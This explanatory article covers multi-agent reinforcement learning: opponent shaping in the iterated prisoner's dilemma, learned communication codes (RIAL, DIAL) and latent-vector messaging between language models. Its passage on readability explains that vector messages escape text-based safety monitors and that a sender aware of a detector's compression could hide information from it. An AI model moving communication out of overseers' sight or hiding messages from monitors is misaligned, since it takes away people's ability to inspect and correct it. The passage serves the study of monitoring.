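# Learning agents that communicate and agents that shape each other's learning

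## Several learners in one environment

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many repetitions, the agent learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts two or more agents in the same environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do.

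Two lines of research grew quickly after researchers began using deep neural networks in this setting around 2016. In emergent communication, researchers give agents a message channel but no language, and the agents develop a code because having one raises their reward. In opponent shaping, an agent anticipates how another agent will learn from their encounters and acts to steer that learning. "Opponent" means any other agent in the game, including one whose interests match. Both lines take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning and many of their test problems from game theory.

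### How a single agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its probability of each action in each situation:

π(a | s; θ) = the probability of taking action a in state s

The θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Training consists of changing θ.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one complete play of the game. Later rewards usually count for less:

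R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less an agent values later rewards than immediate ones. At γ = 0.96, a reward 25 rounds away is worth about 36% of the same reward now, so fairly distant consequences still matter. At γ = 0.5, hardly anything beyond the next few rounds matters.

Policy-gradient methods adjust θ directly. After an episode in which the agent took actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, the simplest version makes this step:

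θ ← θ + δ · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The term with ∇, the gradient, is the direction to change the parameters θ to make the action just taken more likely. The return R scales the change, and the learning rate δ keeps it small. Averaged over many episodes, these steps move θ in the direction that raises expected return fastest. Practical versions subtract a baseline from R, roughly the return the agent would ordinarily get from that state, so that better-than-usual actions become more likely and worse-than-usual ones less likely. Without a baseline, in a game where every reward is zero or negative, the formula would make nearly every action the agent tried less likely, though it would lower the probability of good actions by less.

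### A second learner moves the target

The usual theory behind such methods assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each outcome. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that another agent whose policy never changes is just part of the environment, so single-agent methods suffice. But if the other agent is also learning, its policy changes and the environment is no longer stationary.

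*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should always play paper. Once A adapts, paper is no longer the right choice, even if B's observations stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, an agent's expected return can therefore change even when its own policy does not. Old experience also becomes outdated, because it was collected against a policy the opponent no longer uses.

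The simplest response is to ignore all this. A naive learner improves its own return while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for agent 1's expected return, which depends on both agents' parameters. The naive update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₁ considers changes in θ₁ only. If agent 2 is naive as well, it does the same with V₂ at the same moment, so each agent takes a sensible step against the opponent it had just before the update. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that such independent learners may fail to converge in theory and yet often perform acceptably in practice. How badly the blind spot hurts depends a great deal on the game.

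### Cooperative, zero-sum and general-sum games

In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or rock-paper-scissors, the rewards add up to zero (or, for practical purposes, any other constant), so one side wins what the other loses. In a general-sum game, the rewards need not add up to a constant, so both players can gain or both can lose.

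Changing only the rewards can change the kind of game agents play. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents gathering resources scattered over a field, with a small penalty for each time step. If both agents receive the reward for every item, the best plan is to divide the field between them and finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for the items it picks up itself, an agent may do better by going first for those nearest the other agent, even though collecting everything then takes longer.

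That second arrangement slightly resembles a social dilemma, a general-sum game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Most work on opponent shaping uses social dilemmas, and one of them far more than any other.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

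| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once. Each player then gets −2, though each would have got −1 if both had cooperated. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players play the game repeatedly, and each can base its moves on earlier rounds.

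A full history of play is unwieldy, so much of the research restricts agents to memory-one policies, which look only at the previous round. Five probabilities then describe an agent completely: its chance of cooperating in the opening round, and its chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Three standard policies look like this, with the agent's own last move written first:

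| Policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It became famous for its success in early computer tournaments, but that success depended on which strategies entered. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the conditions they tried. A single mistaken defection can also set two tit-for-tat players retaliating in turn. Tit-for-tat matters for learning agents because of what an opponent learns by playing against it.

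Suppose an agent faces tit-for-tat with γ = 0.96. To get a figure per round, Foerster and colleagues multiply the discounted return by 1 − γ, here 0.04, which turns it into a weighted average. An agent that always cooperates gets −1 in every round, so its average is −1. An agent that always defects gets 0 in the opening round, when tit-for-tat still cooperates, and −2 in every round after that:

0.04 × (0 − 2 × 0.96 − 2 × 0.96² − …) = −2 × 0.96 = −1.92

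In this table, cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates in return one round later, when the player's gain of 2 is worth 1.92 after discounting. Each cooperative move therefore yields a net gain of 0.92, so no mixture of cooperating and defecting beats cooperating throughout. If γ were below 0.5, the returned gain would be worth less than 1 and defecting throughout would be best.

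Against an opponent that always defects, however, defecting is better, since it earns −2 a round and cooperating earns −3. Defecting is also better against an opponent that always cooperates, earning 0 a round rather than −1. So what an opponent learns depends on the strategy it faces, and an agent that cooperates unconditionally gives its opponent a reason to defect.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, quantify this for strategies that react only to the other player's last move. Their condition uses the probability that the co-player cooperates after the learner cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after the learner defects. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, the learner's gradient points towards more cooperation exactly when this difference exceeds c/b. The analysis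 uses undiscounted long-run averages. With the payoffs above, c/b is one half. The difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both unconditional policies. If the two probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, only one strategy in eight exceeds the threshold, which helps to explain why two naive learners usually end up in mutual defection.

### Scores from different payoff tables

A score of −1 is a good result only under the payoffs in the table above. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −1, the worst possible result, for cooperating with a defector. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs over 100 rounds.

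This difference is harmless once noticed, because adding 2 to every entry of the first table produces the second without changing the incentives. Other tables do change the incentives. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* describes the most common values in the literature as 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for the lone defector and 0 for the lone cooperator. With these values, a player who cooperates instead of defecting scores 2 points less if the opponent cooperates but only 1 point less if the opponent defects, and no shifting or rescaling turns this game into the other one. Raw scores from different papers are therefore not comparable. Cooperation rates are safer to compare, although they also depend on the size of the temptation to defect.

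### Why training decides the outcome

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. At γ = 0.96, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, and each receives −1. Two constant defectors are also in equilibrium, and each receives −2. The game has many other equilibria. By the folk theorem, when players of an infinitely repeated game are patient enough, almost any average payoffs the game can produce belong to some Nash equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In some of these equilibria, one player takes the larger share of the gains, as in the strategies known as extortion.

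Game theory alone thus cannot predict where two learners will end up, because the outcome partly depends on their starting policies, the update rule and the step size. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) maps how the outcome varies with the starting policies in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too and gives a poor payoff otherwise. Each policy is a single probability, so every pair of starting policies is a point on a square. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27% of a grid of 441 such points. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it reached cooperation in 8 of 100 runs.

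The learning rate can matter as much as the starting point. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each playing the IPD against all the others and following its own gradient. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections. In both cases the agents first became unforgiving, but with varied rates the slow learners kept more of their initial readiness to return cooperation, and there were enough of them to make cooperating worthwhile. Changing the spread of learning rates was therefore enough to reverse the outcome, even though no agent was far-sighted or altruistic. These agents had exact gradients and very simple strategies, so the result is little direct evidence about neural networks.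 For a different family of learning rules, *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that the learning rate can change how many starting points lead to a particular equilibrium of the IPD.

### Actions that only inform

A move in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) changes the payoffs of the current round and gives the opponent something to react to in the next round. A message channel separates these two effects. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) let each agent choose both an ordinary action that affects the environment and a communication action at every step. The other agents observe the communication action, but it has no direct effect on the environment or on anyone's reward. The messages have no meaning at first. In the paper's tasks, all agents share one reward and each sees only part of the situation,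 so they have a reason to share information.

A message affects the sender's reward only by changing what the receiver does. If the receiver ignores the channel, every message brings the sender the same expected return, so policy gradient provides no signal about which one to send. If the sender's messages are random, the receiver has no reason to use them. If the receiver misreads a useful message, the sender may become less likely to send it again. Each agent needs the other to have learned something already, so a shared code is hard to find by chance even when neither has a motive to mislead.

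The same dependence appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where a policy that rewards cooperation benefits an agent only if the opponent learns to cooperate in response. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models learning as a chain of joint policies, in which the agents play, all of them update on what happened, and the changed policies produce the next round of experience. A naive learner takes each joint policy as given, even though its actions affect the next one because, as Meulemans and colleagues observe, they enter the histories from which the other agents learn. Research on invented codes and research on opponent shaping therefore both study what happens when each agent's behaviour is another agent's training data.

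## How RIAL and DIAL agents learn a one-bit code

Before 2016, most researchers gave communicating agents a protocol in advance, and the few systems that learned one worked on small problems and needed much hand-tuning. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster and colleagues gave neural network agents a channel that carried as little as one bit per step, and the agents learned what to use the bit for during training. The paper compared two methods, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) and differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). RIAL treats a message as another action to learn by trial and error. DIAL connects the agents' networks during training, so that the receiver's errors directly adjust the sender's messages.

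### The joint exploration problem

The sender and receiver have to learn matching rules, and they can easily fail even in a tiny task. Suppose the sender sees a red or a green card and sends a 0 or a 1, and the receiver has to name the colour. Two of the sender's four possible rules distinguish the colours, and the other two always send the same bit. The receiver also has four rules for turning a bit into a colour. Only two of the sixteen combinations always give the right answer. In two others, each agent's rule would work with a matching partner, but the two rules are opposites, so the answer is always wrong.

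An agent has far more possible policies in longer tasks, because what it sends can depend on everything it has seen so far. In one task that Foerster and colleagues used, which lasts at most ten steps, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies.

### RIAL: messages as actions

RIAL uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates a Q-value for each action. The Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each step, training computes an error:

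error = (reward + γ · highest Q-value in the next situation) − Q-value of the action taken

It then changes the network's parameters to reduce this error. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but in these experiments it chose an action at random 5% of the time to keep trying alternatives.

At each step, a RIAL agent's network receives the agent's observation, the messages the other agents sent one step earlier, and the agent's own previous action and message. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from step to step. It outputs one set of Q-values for actions and another for messages, and the agent chooses from each set separately. An agent with 10 actions and 16 messages therefore needs 26 outputs, rather than the 160 needed to score every action-message pair.

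Q-learning programs usually store old experience and train on it repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Foerster and colleagues turned it off because of the moving-target problem, and found this essential for good performance.

RIAL agents can learn separately or share parameters. When they share, training adjusts a single network and every agent runs a copy of it. The copies still behave differently because each has its own observations and memory and receives its agent's ID number. Sharing leaves fewer parameters to learn, and any change in the code reaches all the agents at once.

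Even when the agents share parameters, a RIAL sender learns about its messages only from the reward that follows. If the team does badly, the update contains no information about whether the message was useless or the receiver misread it.

### DIAL: gradients through the channel

DIAL agents still use Q-values to choose actions, but the network produces the message directly, as a real number m. This number passes through a small unit that works differently in training and in use:

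in training: message = logistic(m + noise)

in use: message = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A receiver might get 0.93 during training and exactly 1 afterwards.

During training, the message is just another input to the receiver's network. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, can therefore work out how the receiver's error would change if the message were slightly higher or lower, and carry that result back into the sender:

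change in receiver's squared error per change in sender's parameters = (change in squared error per change in message) × (change in message per change in m) × (change in m per change in sender's parameters)

A hard threshold would break this chain. Its output is constant except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. DIAL therefore uses a smooth function during training and applies the threshold only afterwards.

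DIAL also scales better to longer messages. RIAL needs a Q-value for each possible message, so four bits require 16 outputs, and each update trains only the Q-value of the message the agent sent. DIAL needs one output per bit and gets a gradient for every bit at once.

### Why the sender's Q-learning signal averages to zero

Foerster and colleagues show the difference between the methods with a small example. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees a different random bit s₂, receives the message and chooses an action a₂, either 1 or 2. The shared reward is

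r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂)

which is +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. If agent 2 knew s₁, it could win every time.

Before the agents have a code, agent 2's choice does not depend on s₁, so rewards of +1 and −1 are equally likely whatever it does. Agent 1's average reward is therefore zero after either message. Its Q-values are also zero, so the expected error in its Q-learning update is zero. Individual rewards push its estimates up and down at random, but neither message gains an advantage.

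In DIAL, the average update to the sender's parameters θ depends instead on

E[(Q(s₂, m, a₂) − r) · ∂Q(s₂, m, a₂)/∂m · ∂m(s₁)/∂θ]

The reward now appears multiplied by ∂Q/∂m, the sensitivity of the receiver's estimate to the message, and that sensitivity varies with s₂ and a₂. Suppose that an untrained receiver's random starting weights give it the estimate Q = 0.1m when s₂ + a₂ is even and Q = 0 when it is odd. Suppose also that m starts at 0, and leave out the noise and the logistic function. Gradient descent then moves m, on average, in the direction of r · ∂Q/∂m:

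| s₁ | s₂ + a₂ | Reward r | ∂Q/∂m | r · ∂Q/∂m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | +1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0 | odd | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | even | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | odd | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward averages zero for both values of s₁, but the last column averages +0.05 when s₁ is 0 and −0.05 when it is 1. Training therefore raises m in one case and lowers it in the other, and the message begins to reveal s₁. Different starting weights could produce the reverse code, which would work equally well. If ∂Q/∂m were the same in all four rows, the products would also average zero, but an exact match is very unlikely with random weights.

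### The switch riddle

The main test came from a well-known riddle in which a warden keeps prisoners in separate cells and each day picks one at random to visit a room with a light switch. The visitor can see the switch, change it, and announce that every prisoner has been in the room. If the announcement is true, all the prisoners go free; otherwise, they all die. In the riddle the prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but the agents had to learn one. They received +1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a false one and 0 if time ran out. The switch was their one-bit channel, and only the day's visitor could read it.

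Foerster and colleagues ran the game for six days with three prisoners and ten days with four. Because visits are random, all the prisoners enter the room in that time in only about 74% of three-prisoner episodes and 78% of four-prisoner episodes, so no strategy could succeed in every episode. The researchers therefore scored each method relative to the best result possible with full knowledge of who had visited.

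With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without shared parameters, and clearly beat agents that had no channel. DIAL with shared parameters learned it much sooner than RIAL. The researchers sampled 1,000 episodes and summarised the agents' behaviour as a decision tree to see what code DIAL had found. From the third day on, a visitor only needs to know whether one or two prisoners have been in the room before, because if all three had, the third would already have announced it. The agents use one switch position for each case. An agent that finds the switch in the "two" position on its first visit must be the third prisoner and can safely announce.

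The problem was harder with four prisoners. DIAL with shared parameters again did best, and DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with sharing. RIAL agents with separate parameters did no better than agents without a channel. Although they had the means to solve the problem, they never settled on a common code.

### The two digit games

The other two tasks used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In the colour-digit game, each of two agents sees a digit in red or green, sends one bit and then chooses between two actions. Each agent gains or loses 2 points depending on its action, its own colour and whether its partner's digit is odd or even. It also gains or loses 1 point depending on its action, its own digit and its partner's colour. One bit cannot convey both a digit's colour and whether it is odd or even. The agents can average 4 points between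 them if both use the bit to signal odd or even, but only 2 if both use it to signal colour.

A colour code is therefore hard to abandon, because if the sender alone switches to signalling odd or even, its partner will misread the bit as a colour. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, RIAL fluctuated around such inferior codes, while agents without a channel stayed at zero. DIAL did much better than both, but it reached the best code only with shared parameters.

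In the multi-step game, each agent has to name its partner's digit. The agents exchange one bit per step and guess at the fifth step, so only four messages can inform the guess. Identifying one of ten digits takes at least four bits, since three distinguish only eight. The agents have to give each bit a different meaning, but they get no reward until the final guess, when each correct answer earns 0.5. RIAL agents failed to learn the task, while DIAL agents reached optimal performance with a binary code in which each digit had its own pattern of bits.

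### Why the channel needs noise

Training messages can take any value between 0 and 1, so a DIAL sender could encode several facts in one number, for example by sending 0.1 for one digit and 0.2 for another. The receiver would learn to tell these values apart, but the hard threshold would later turn both into the same bit.

Noise makes such fine distinctions unreliable. It also pushes messages towards the extremes, where the logistic function is nearly flat. With σ = 2, the value used in most of the experiments, a typical disturbance to m = 0 shifts the message from 0.5 to about 0.12 or 0.88. At m = 8, the same disturbance leaves the message above 0.997. In the switch riddle, the values of m bunched around the centre when agents trained without noise, but formed two separate clusters when they trained with it. Foerster and colleagues estimate that once σ exceeds 2, the channel can reliably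 carry only two distinct values, or one bit.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much the agents would gain by cheating. In a version of the multi-step game with a single useful bit, agents trained at σ = 0.5 kept only about 70% of their training score once the threshold was applied. With four useful bits, which are enough to identify a digit without cheating, the same noise level caused no loss. Foerster and colleagues relate the result to the question of why human language uses discrete units, although here the task imposed discreteness from the start.

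### What centralised training assumes

DIAL uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, one algorithm has access to every agent's network and can pass any information between the agents. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and memory, and receives information from the others only through the channel. This suits a team of robots that one developer trains in a simulator. RIAL with separate parameters does not need this access, but it was the version that failed with four prisoners.

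DIAL also assumes that the sender's parameters should change to reduce the receiver's errors. This makes sense in a team with a shared reward, because a receiver with more accurate estimates chooses better actions, which benefit the sender equally. In a poker game, the same gradient would train a player to reveal its cards, because that would improve its rival's predictions. A rival also wouldn't normally give the other side's training access to its network. Channels between agents with conflicting interests therefore need different methods.

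### From learned vectors to language models

DIAL converts its messages to bits because its tasks require it, but the method works equally well with continuous messages. Later systems such as CommNet, TarMAC and IC3Net let agents exchange learned vectors, or lists of real numbers, according to *Beyond Tokens*, Liu's (2026) survey of how language models communicate without text. In *SANEmerg*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a channel for agents that manage wireless networks. The channel ranks the components of each message by their contribution to the task and sends the most useful ones first when bandwidth is short. They report up to 28% better performance than earlier learned channels, with 46% less bandwidth.

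Unlike RIAL and DIAL agents, language models already share a language. According to Deng, Liu and Zhu's *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), language models communicate through text in every deployed system where several of them work together. But text is slow to produce, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Text also leaves out a lot of information. Liu estimates that a single token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, and choosing one token discards the alternatives and the probabilities the model assigned to them.

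Researchers have therefore tried sending the model's internal vectors instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The model also stores vectors called keys and values in a key-value cache, which lets it use earlier text without processing it again. Under the right conditions, a second model that receives this cache can continue as if it had processed the text itself.

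*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a training method that closely resembles DIAL's. It connects two language models through a small network, the fuser, which translates the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's. Gradients from the receiver's errors in predicting text pass back into the fuser. A gate at each layer controls whether the sender's information enters. Like DIAL's message unit, the gate is smooth in training and strictly on or off in use. Unlike in DIAL, both language models stay frozen, so the sender never learns what to send and training improves only the translation.

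In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to train the communication itself. They cite the 2016 work as an example of how discrete messages block learning between agents, and propose DiffMAS, in which a series of agents adds to a common cache and the last one writes the answer. In their mathematical account, gradients flow through all the agents. But in their outline of the training procedure, the earlier agents build the cache without any updates and training adjusts only a small add-on to the final agent, which would mainly teach that agent to read the cache.

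### Gains in speed and accuracy

The gain in speed is better established. Cache-to-Cache was on average 2.5 times as fast as text. In one test with two small models, Fu and colleagues measured 1,596 milliseconds per question with text and 445 with the cache. With text, the sender spent 1,312 milliseconds writing its message.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, get a larger speed-up without any training. In LatentMAS, agents built on the same model reason by feeding hidden states back in as input instead of choosing words. Each agent passes its cache to the next, and only the last one writes text. These teams were 4 to 4.3 times as fast as equivalent teams that used text, and used 71% to 84% fewer tokens. However, a cache is much bigger than a written message. Liu points out that over a slow network, or with a short prompt, moving the cache can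 take longer than using text.

The LatentMAS paper reports accuracy gains of up to 14.6%, but that figure compares a team with a single model. Against teams using text, the average gain was 2.8% or 4.6%, depending on how the agents were organised, and text did slightly better on some tests. Cache-to-Cache improved accuracy over text by roughly 3% to 5%. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), which combines the intermediate vectors of two models partway through their computation, reports improvements of up to 27% with less than a quarter of the computation.

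On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, DiffMAS scored 76.7% with the model Qwen3-8B, against 50.0% for a team using text, a difference of eight problems. But DiffMAS had been trained on 210 mathematics examples, and the text team apparently had no comparable training, so the channel may not account for the whole difference. In the same comparison by Yu and colleagues, Cache-to-Cache scored 0%. Its fuser had been trained on general instructions and conversations, and the result suggests that a learned channel can fail badly on material unlike its training data.

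Other evidence casts doubt on whether the messages themselves produce all of these gains. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which internal vectors matched text but never beat it. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS by replacing the sender's message with one it had produced for a different question. On competition mathematics problems, the genuine message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 percentage points over no message, and the message for a different question raised it by 8.33 points. Only the other 6.67 points depended on what the sender had worked out about the problem. With the larger Qwen3-8B, only 1.88 of the 10 points gained did, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

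The tests used only 60 problems for one model and 40 for the other, so the exact split is uncertain. But if the benefit came purely from communication, the wrong message should not have helped. On easier arithmetic problems, Zhang and Emu found the opposite pattern for the smaller model. A message about another question lowered its accuracy by 6.17 points, and the relevant content raised it by 5.17. The total effect of −1 point would have suggested that the channel did almost nothing.

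Internal vectors are also much harder to transfer between models than text. Deng and colleagues gave one model a passage containing a fact and a second model the same passage with the fact blanked out. The second model recovered the missing fact well above the baseline rate, even without training, when it kept its own cache and also had access to the first model's. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers overwrote parts of its cache with very similar vectors. All their attempts to share vectors between models from different families also failed. Cache-to-Cache connects models from different families, but it has to train a fuser first. Separately trained models have no common code for their internal vectors, much like the RIAL agents with separate parameters.

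### The cost in readability

A written message is also a record that people can check. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) observes that third parties can no longer follow the exchange when agents send internal vectors instead. Safety monitors that look for warning signs in text then have no text to check until the final answer.

As a partial remedy, Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode to LatentMAS that converts the agents' internal reasoning into text. The text is a translation rather than an exact record, and if a language model produces it, the model may fill gaps from its own knowledge. Liu suggests another partial remedy for agents that belong to different organisations, in which they exchange a short public statement that people can inspect, along with vectors that carry the detail.

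That arrangement works only if someone can check that the two agree. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small network to extract facts from a cache and compare them with the sender's public statement. In an artificial test, it caught 93.1% of the messages the researchers had swapped for others, at a setting meant to flag 5% of genuine messages by mistake. But the network reads a compressed copy of the cache, and some changes to the original leave that copy unchanged. A sender that knew how the compression worked could use such changes to hide information without the network detecting it.

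## Whether invented languages have structure and can be read

The code that DIAL agents found for the switch riddle can be written as a small decision tree, because the channel carries one bit and the game has few situations. Agents that send several symbols about thousands of objects can do equally well with a code that no person can follow. Researchers want to know whether the symbols have stable meanings that combine, as words do, and whether the messages affect the receiver at all.

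### From Lewis's signalling games to photographs

Much of this research uses the referential game, in which a sender sees a target object and sends one or more symbols, and a receiver uses them to pick the target from several candidates. Both get a reward if the receiver is right. The game descends from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, in which a signal has no meaning until the two players settle on a use for it. Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending a message does not reduce the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, note that these games have many equilibria, in which the players may share a precise language, a vague one or none.

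Their own version used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round both agents saw two photographs, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender then sent the receiver one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After training, the receiver picked the right photograph in 99% or 100% of test rounds.

One type of sender managed this with only two symbols, even when it had 100 available. Lazaridou and colleagues noticed that the two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. A later replication by Bouchacourt and Baroni makes that interpretation doubtful. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) reports that agents trained on photographs communicated almost as well about patches of random noise, which contain nothing living or non-living. The symbols probably indicated how the two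 pictures differed in some shallow visual property. Two symbols would be enough to tell the receiver whether the target is, for example, the brighter or darker picture.

### A compositional code and an arbitrary one

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. Suppose the objects are red or blue, and circles or squares, and each message has two symbols:

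| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ba |
| Blue square | bb | ab |

Both codes identify every object. In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the arbitrary code, the second symbol also happens to give the shape, but the meaning of the first depends on the second, so "a" means red for a circle and blue for a square.

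The difference matters when the agents meet a new combination, such as a blue square. With the compositional code, the sender can combine the symbols for blue and square, and the receiver can work out what "bb" means. With the arbitrary code, a receiver that knows only the other three messages has seen an initial "a" only for a red object, so it might well take "ab" for a red square. A compositional code also needs fewer conventions as the number of colours and shapes grows. With ten of each, the agents have to agree on 20 symbol meanings rather than 100 messages.

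The standard measure of this structure is topographic similarity, the correlation, across all pairs of objects, between how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ. In the compositional code, objects that differ in one attribute have messages that differ in one symbol, so the correlation is 1. In the arbitrary code, a red circle and a red square have the same colour but share no symbols, while a red circle and a blue square share a symbol but no attributes. The correlation over the six pairs is −0.5.

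Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, add two stricter measures. Positional disentanglement checks whether each position in the message is about one attribute only:

average over positions of (I₁ − I₂) / H

I₁ is the information the symbol in that position gives about the attribute it reveals most about, I₂ is the information it gives about the attribute it reveals second most about, and H is the total information the symbol carries. The compositional code above scores 1 and the arbitrary one scores 0.5. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order and uses only how often each symbol occurs. The compositional code scores 0 on this measure, because "a" means red in one position and circle in the other. A perfectly regular code can therefore fail a measure designed for a different kind of regularity.

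### Why agents avoid compositional codes

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested when such codes appear. Each of its 64 objects had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. An answerer agent saw an object, and a questioner agent had to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Only the questioner knew which two. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner answered. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest to see whether the code extended to new combinations.

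With 64 symbols each, the agents reached 100% accuracy on the training objects without any real dialogue. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols as a catalogue number for the object. On new objects, which had no agreed number, the pair got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time.

The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for the questioner, enough for one per attribute, and twelve for the answerer, enough for one per value. The agents still did not use them that way. The questioner conveyed its whole task in the first round, and the answerer identified the required pair of values with a combination of two symbols, neither of which had a fixed meaning. Results on new objects improved but remained poor.

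A compositional code appeared only when Kottur and colleagues limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so its symbols had to mean the same thing in both. When the questioner asked about colour, for example, "1" always meant blue. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%. All three codes had earned full reward in training, so reward alone did not favour the one people could read.

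### Generalisation without compositionality

The test set in that experiment had only about 13 objects, and Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that agents are more likely to memorise when there are few possible objects. They varied the number of attributes from two to four and the number of values per attribute from 4 to 100. Their receiver had to reconstruct the object from the message instead of picking it from a set of candidates. They held back 10% of the combinations for testing and counted only pairs of agents that had mastered the training set.

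Agents handled new combinations better in larger worlds, with a rank correlation of 0.86. In large worlds they were almost perfect, without special restrictions on memory. But the codes that generalised were not especially compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues compared accuracy on new objects with their three measures of compositionality in 141 settings, and found a significant correlation in only four. Chance would produce roughly that many with three measures and a 1% significance threshold. In one setting with 10,000 possible objects, codes with over 98% accuracy on new ones had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72.

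One of the more orderly codes, for example, used three symbols to describe two attributes. The researchers scrambled parts of the messages and checked what the receiver still got right. The third symbol alone was enough to identify the first attribute 89% of the time, and the second symbol alone was enough to identify the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol was nearly useless by itself, but it resolved the ambiguities that the other two left, and with its help the receiver got each attribute right every time. A person who worked out only the two main symbols would understand most messages and misread the rest.

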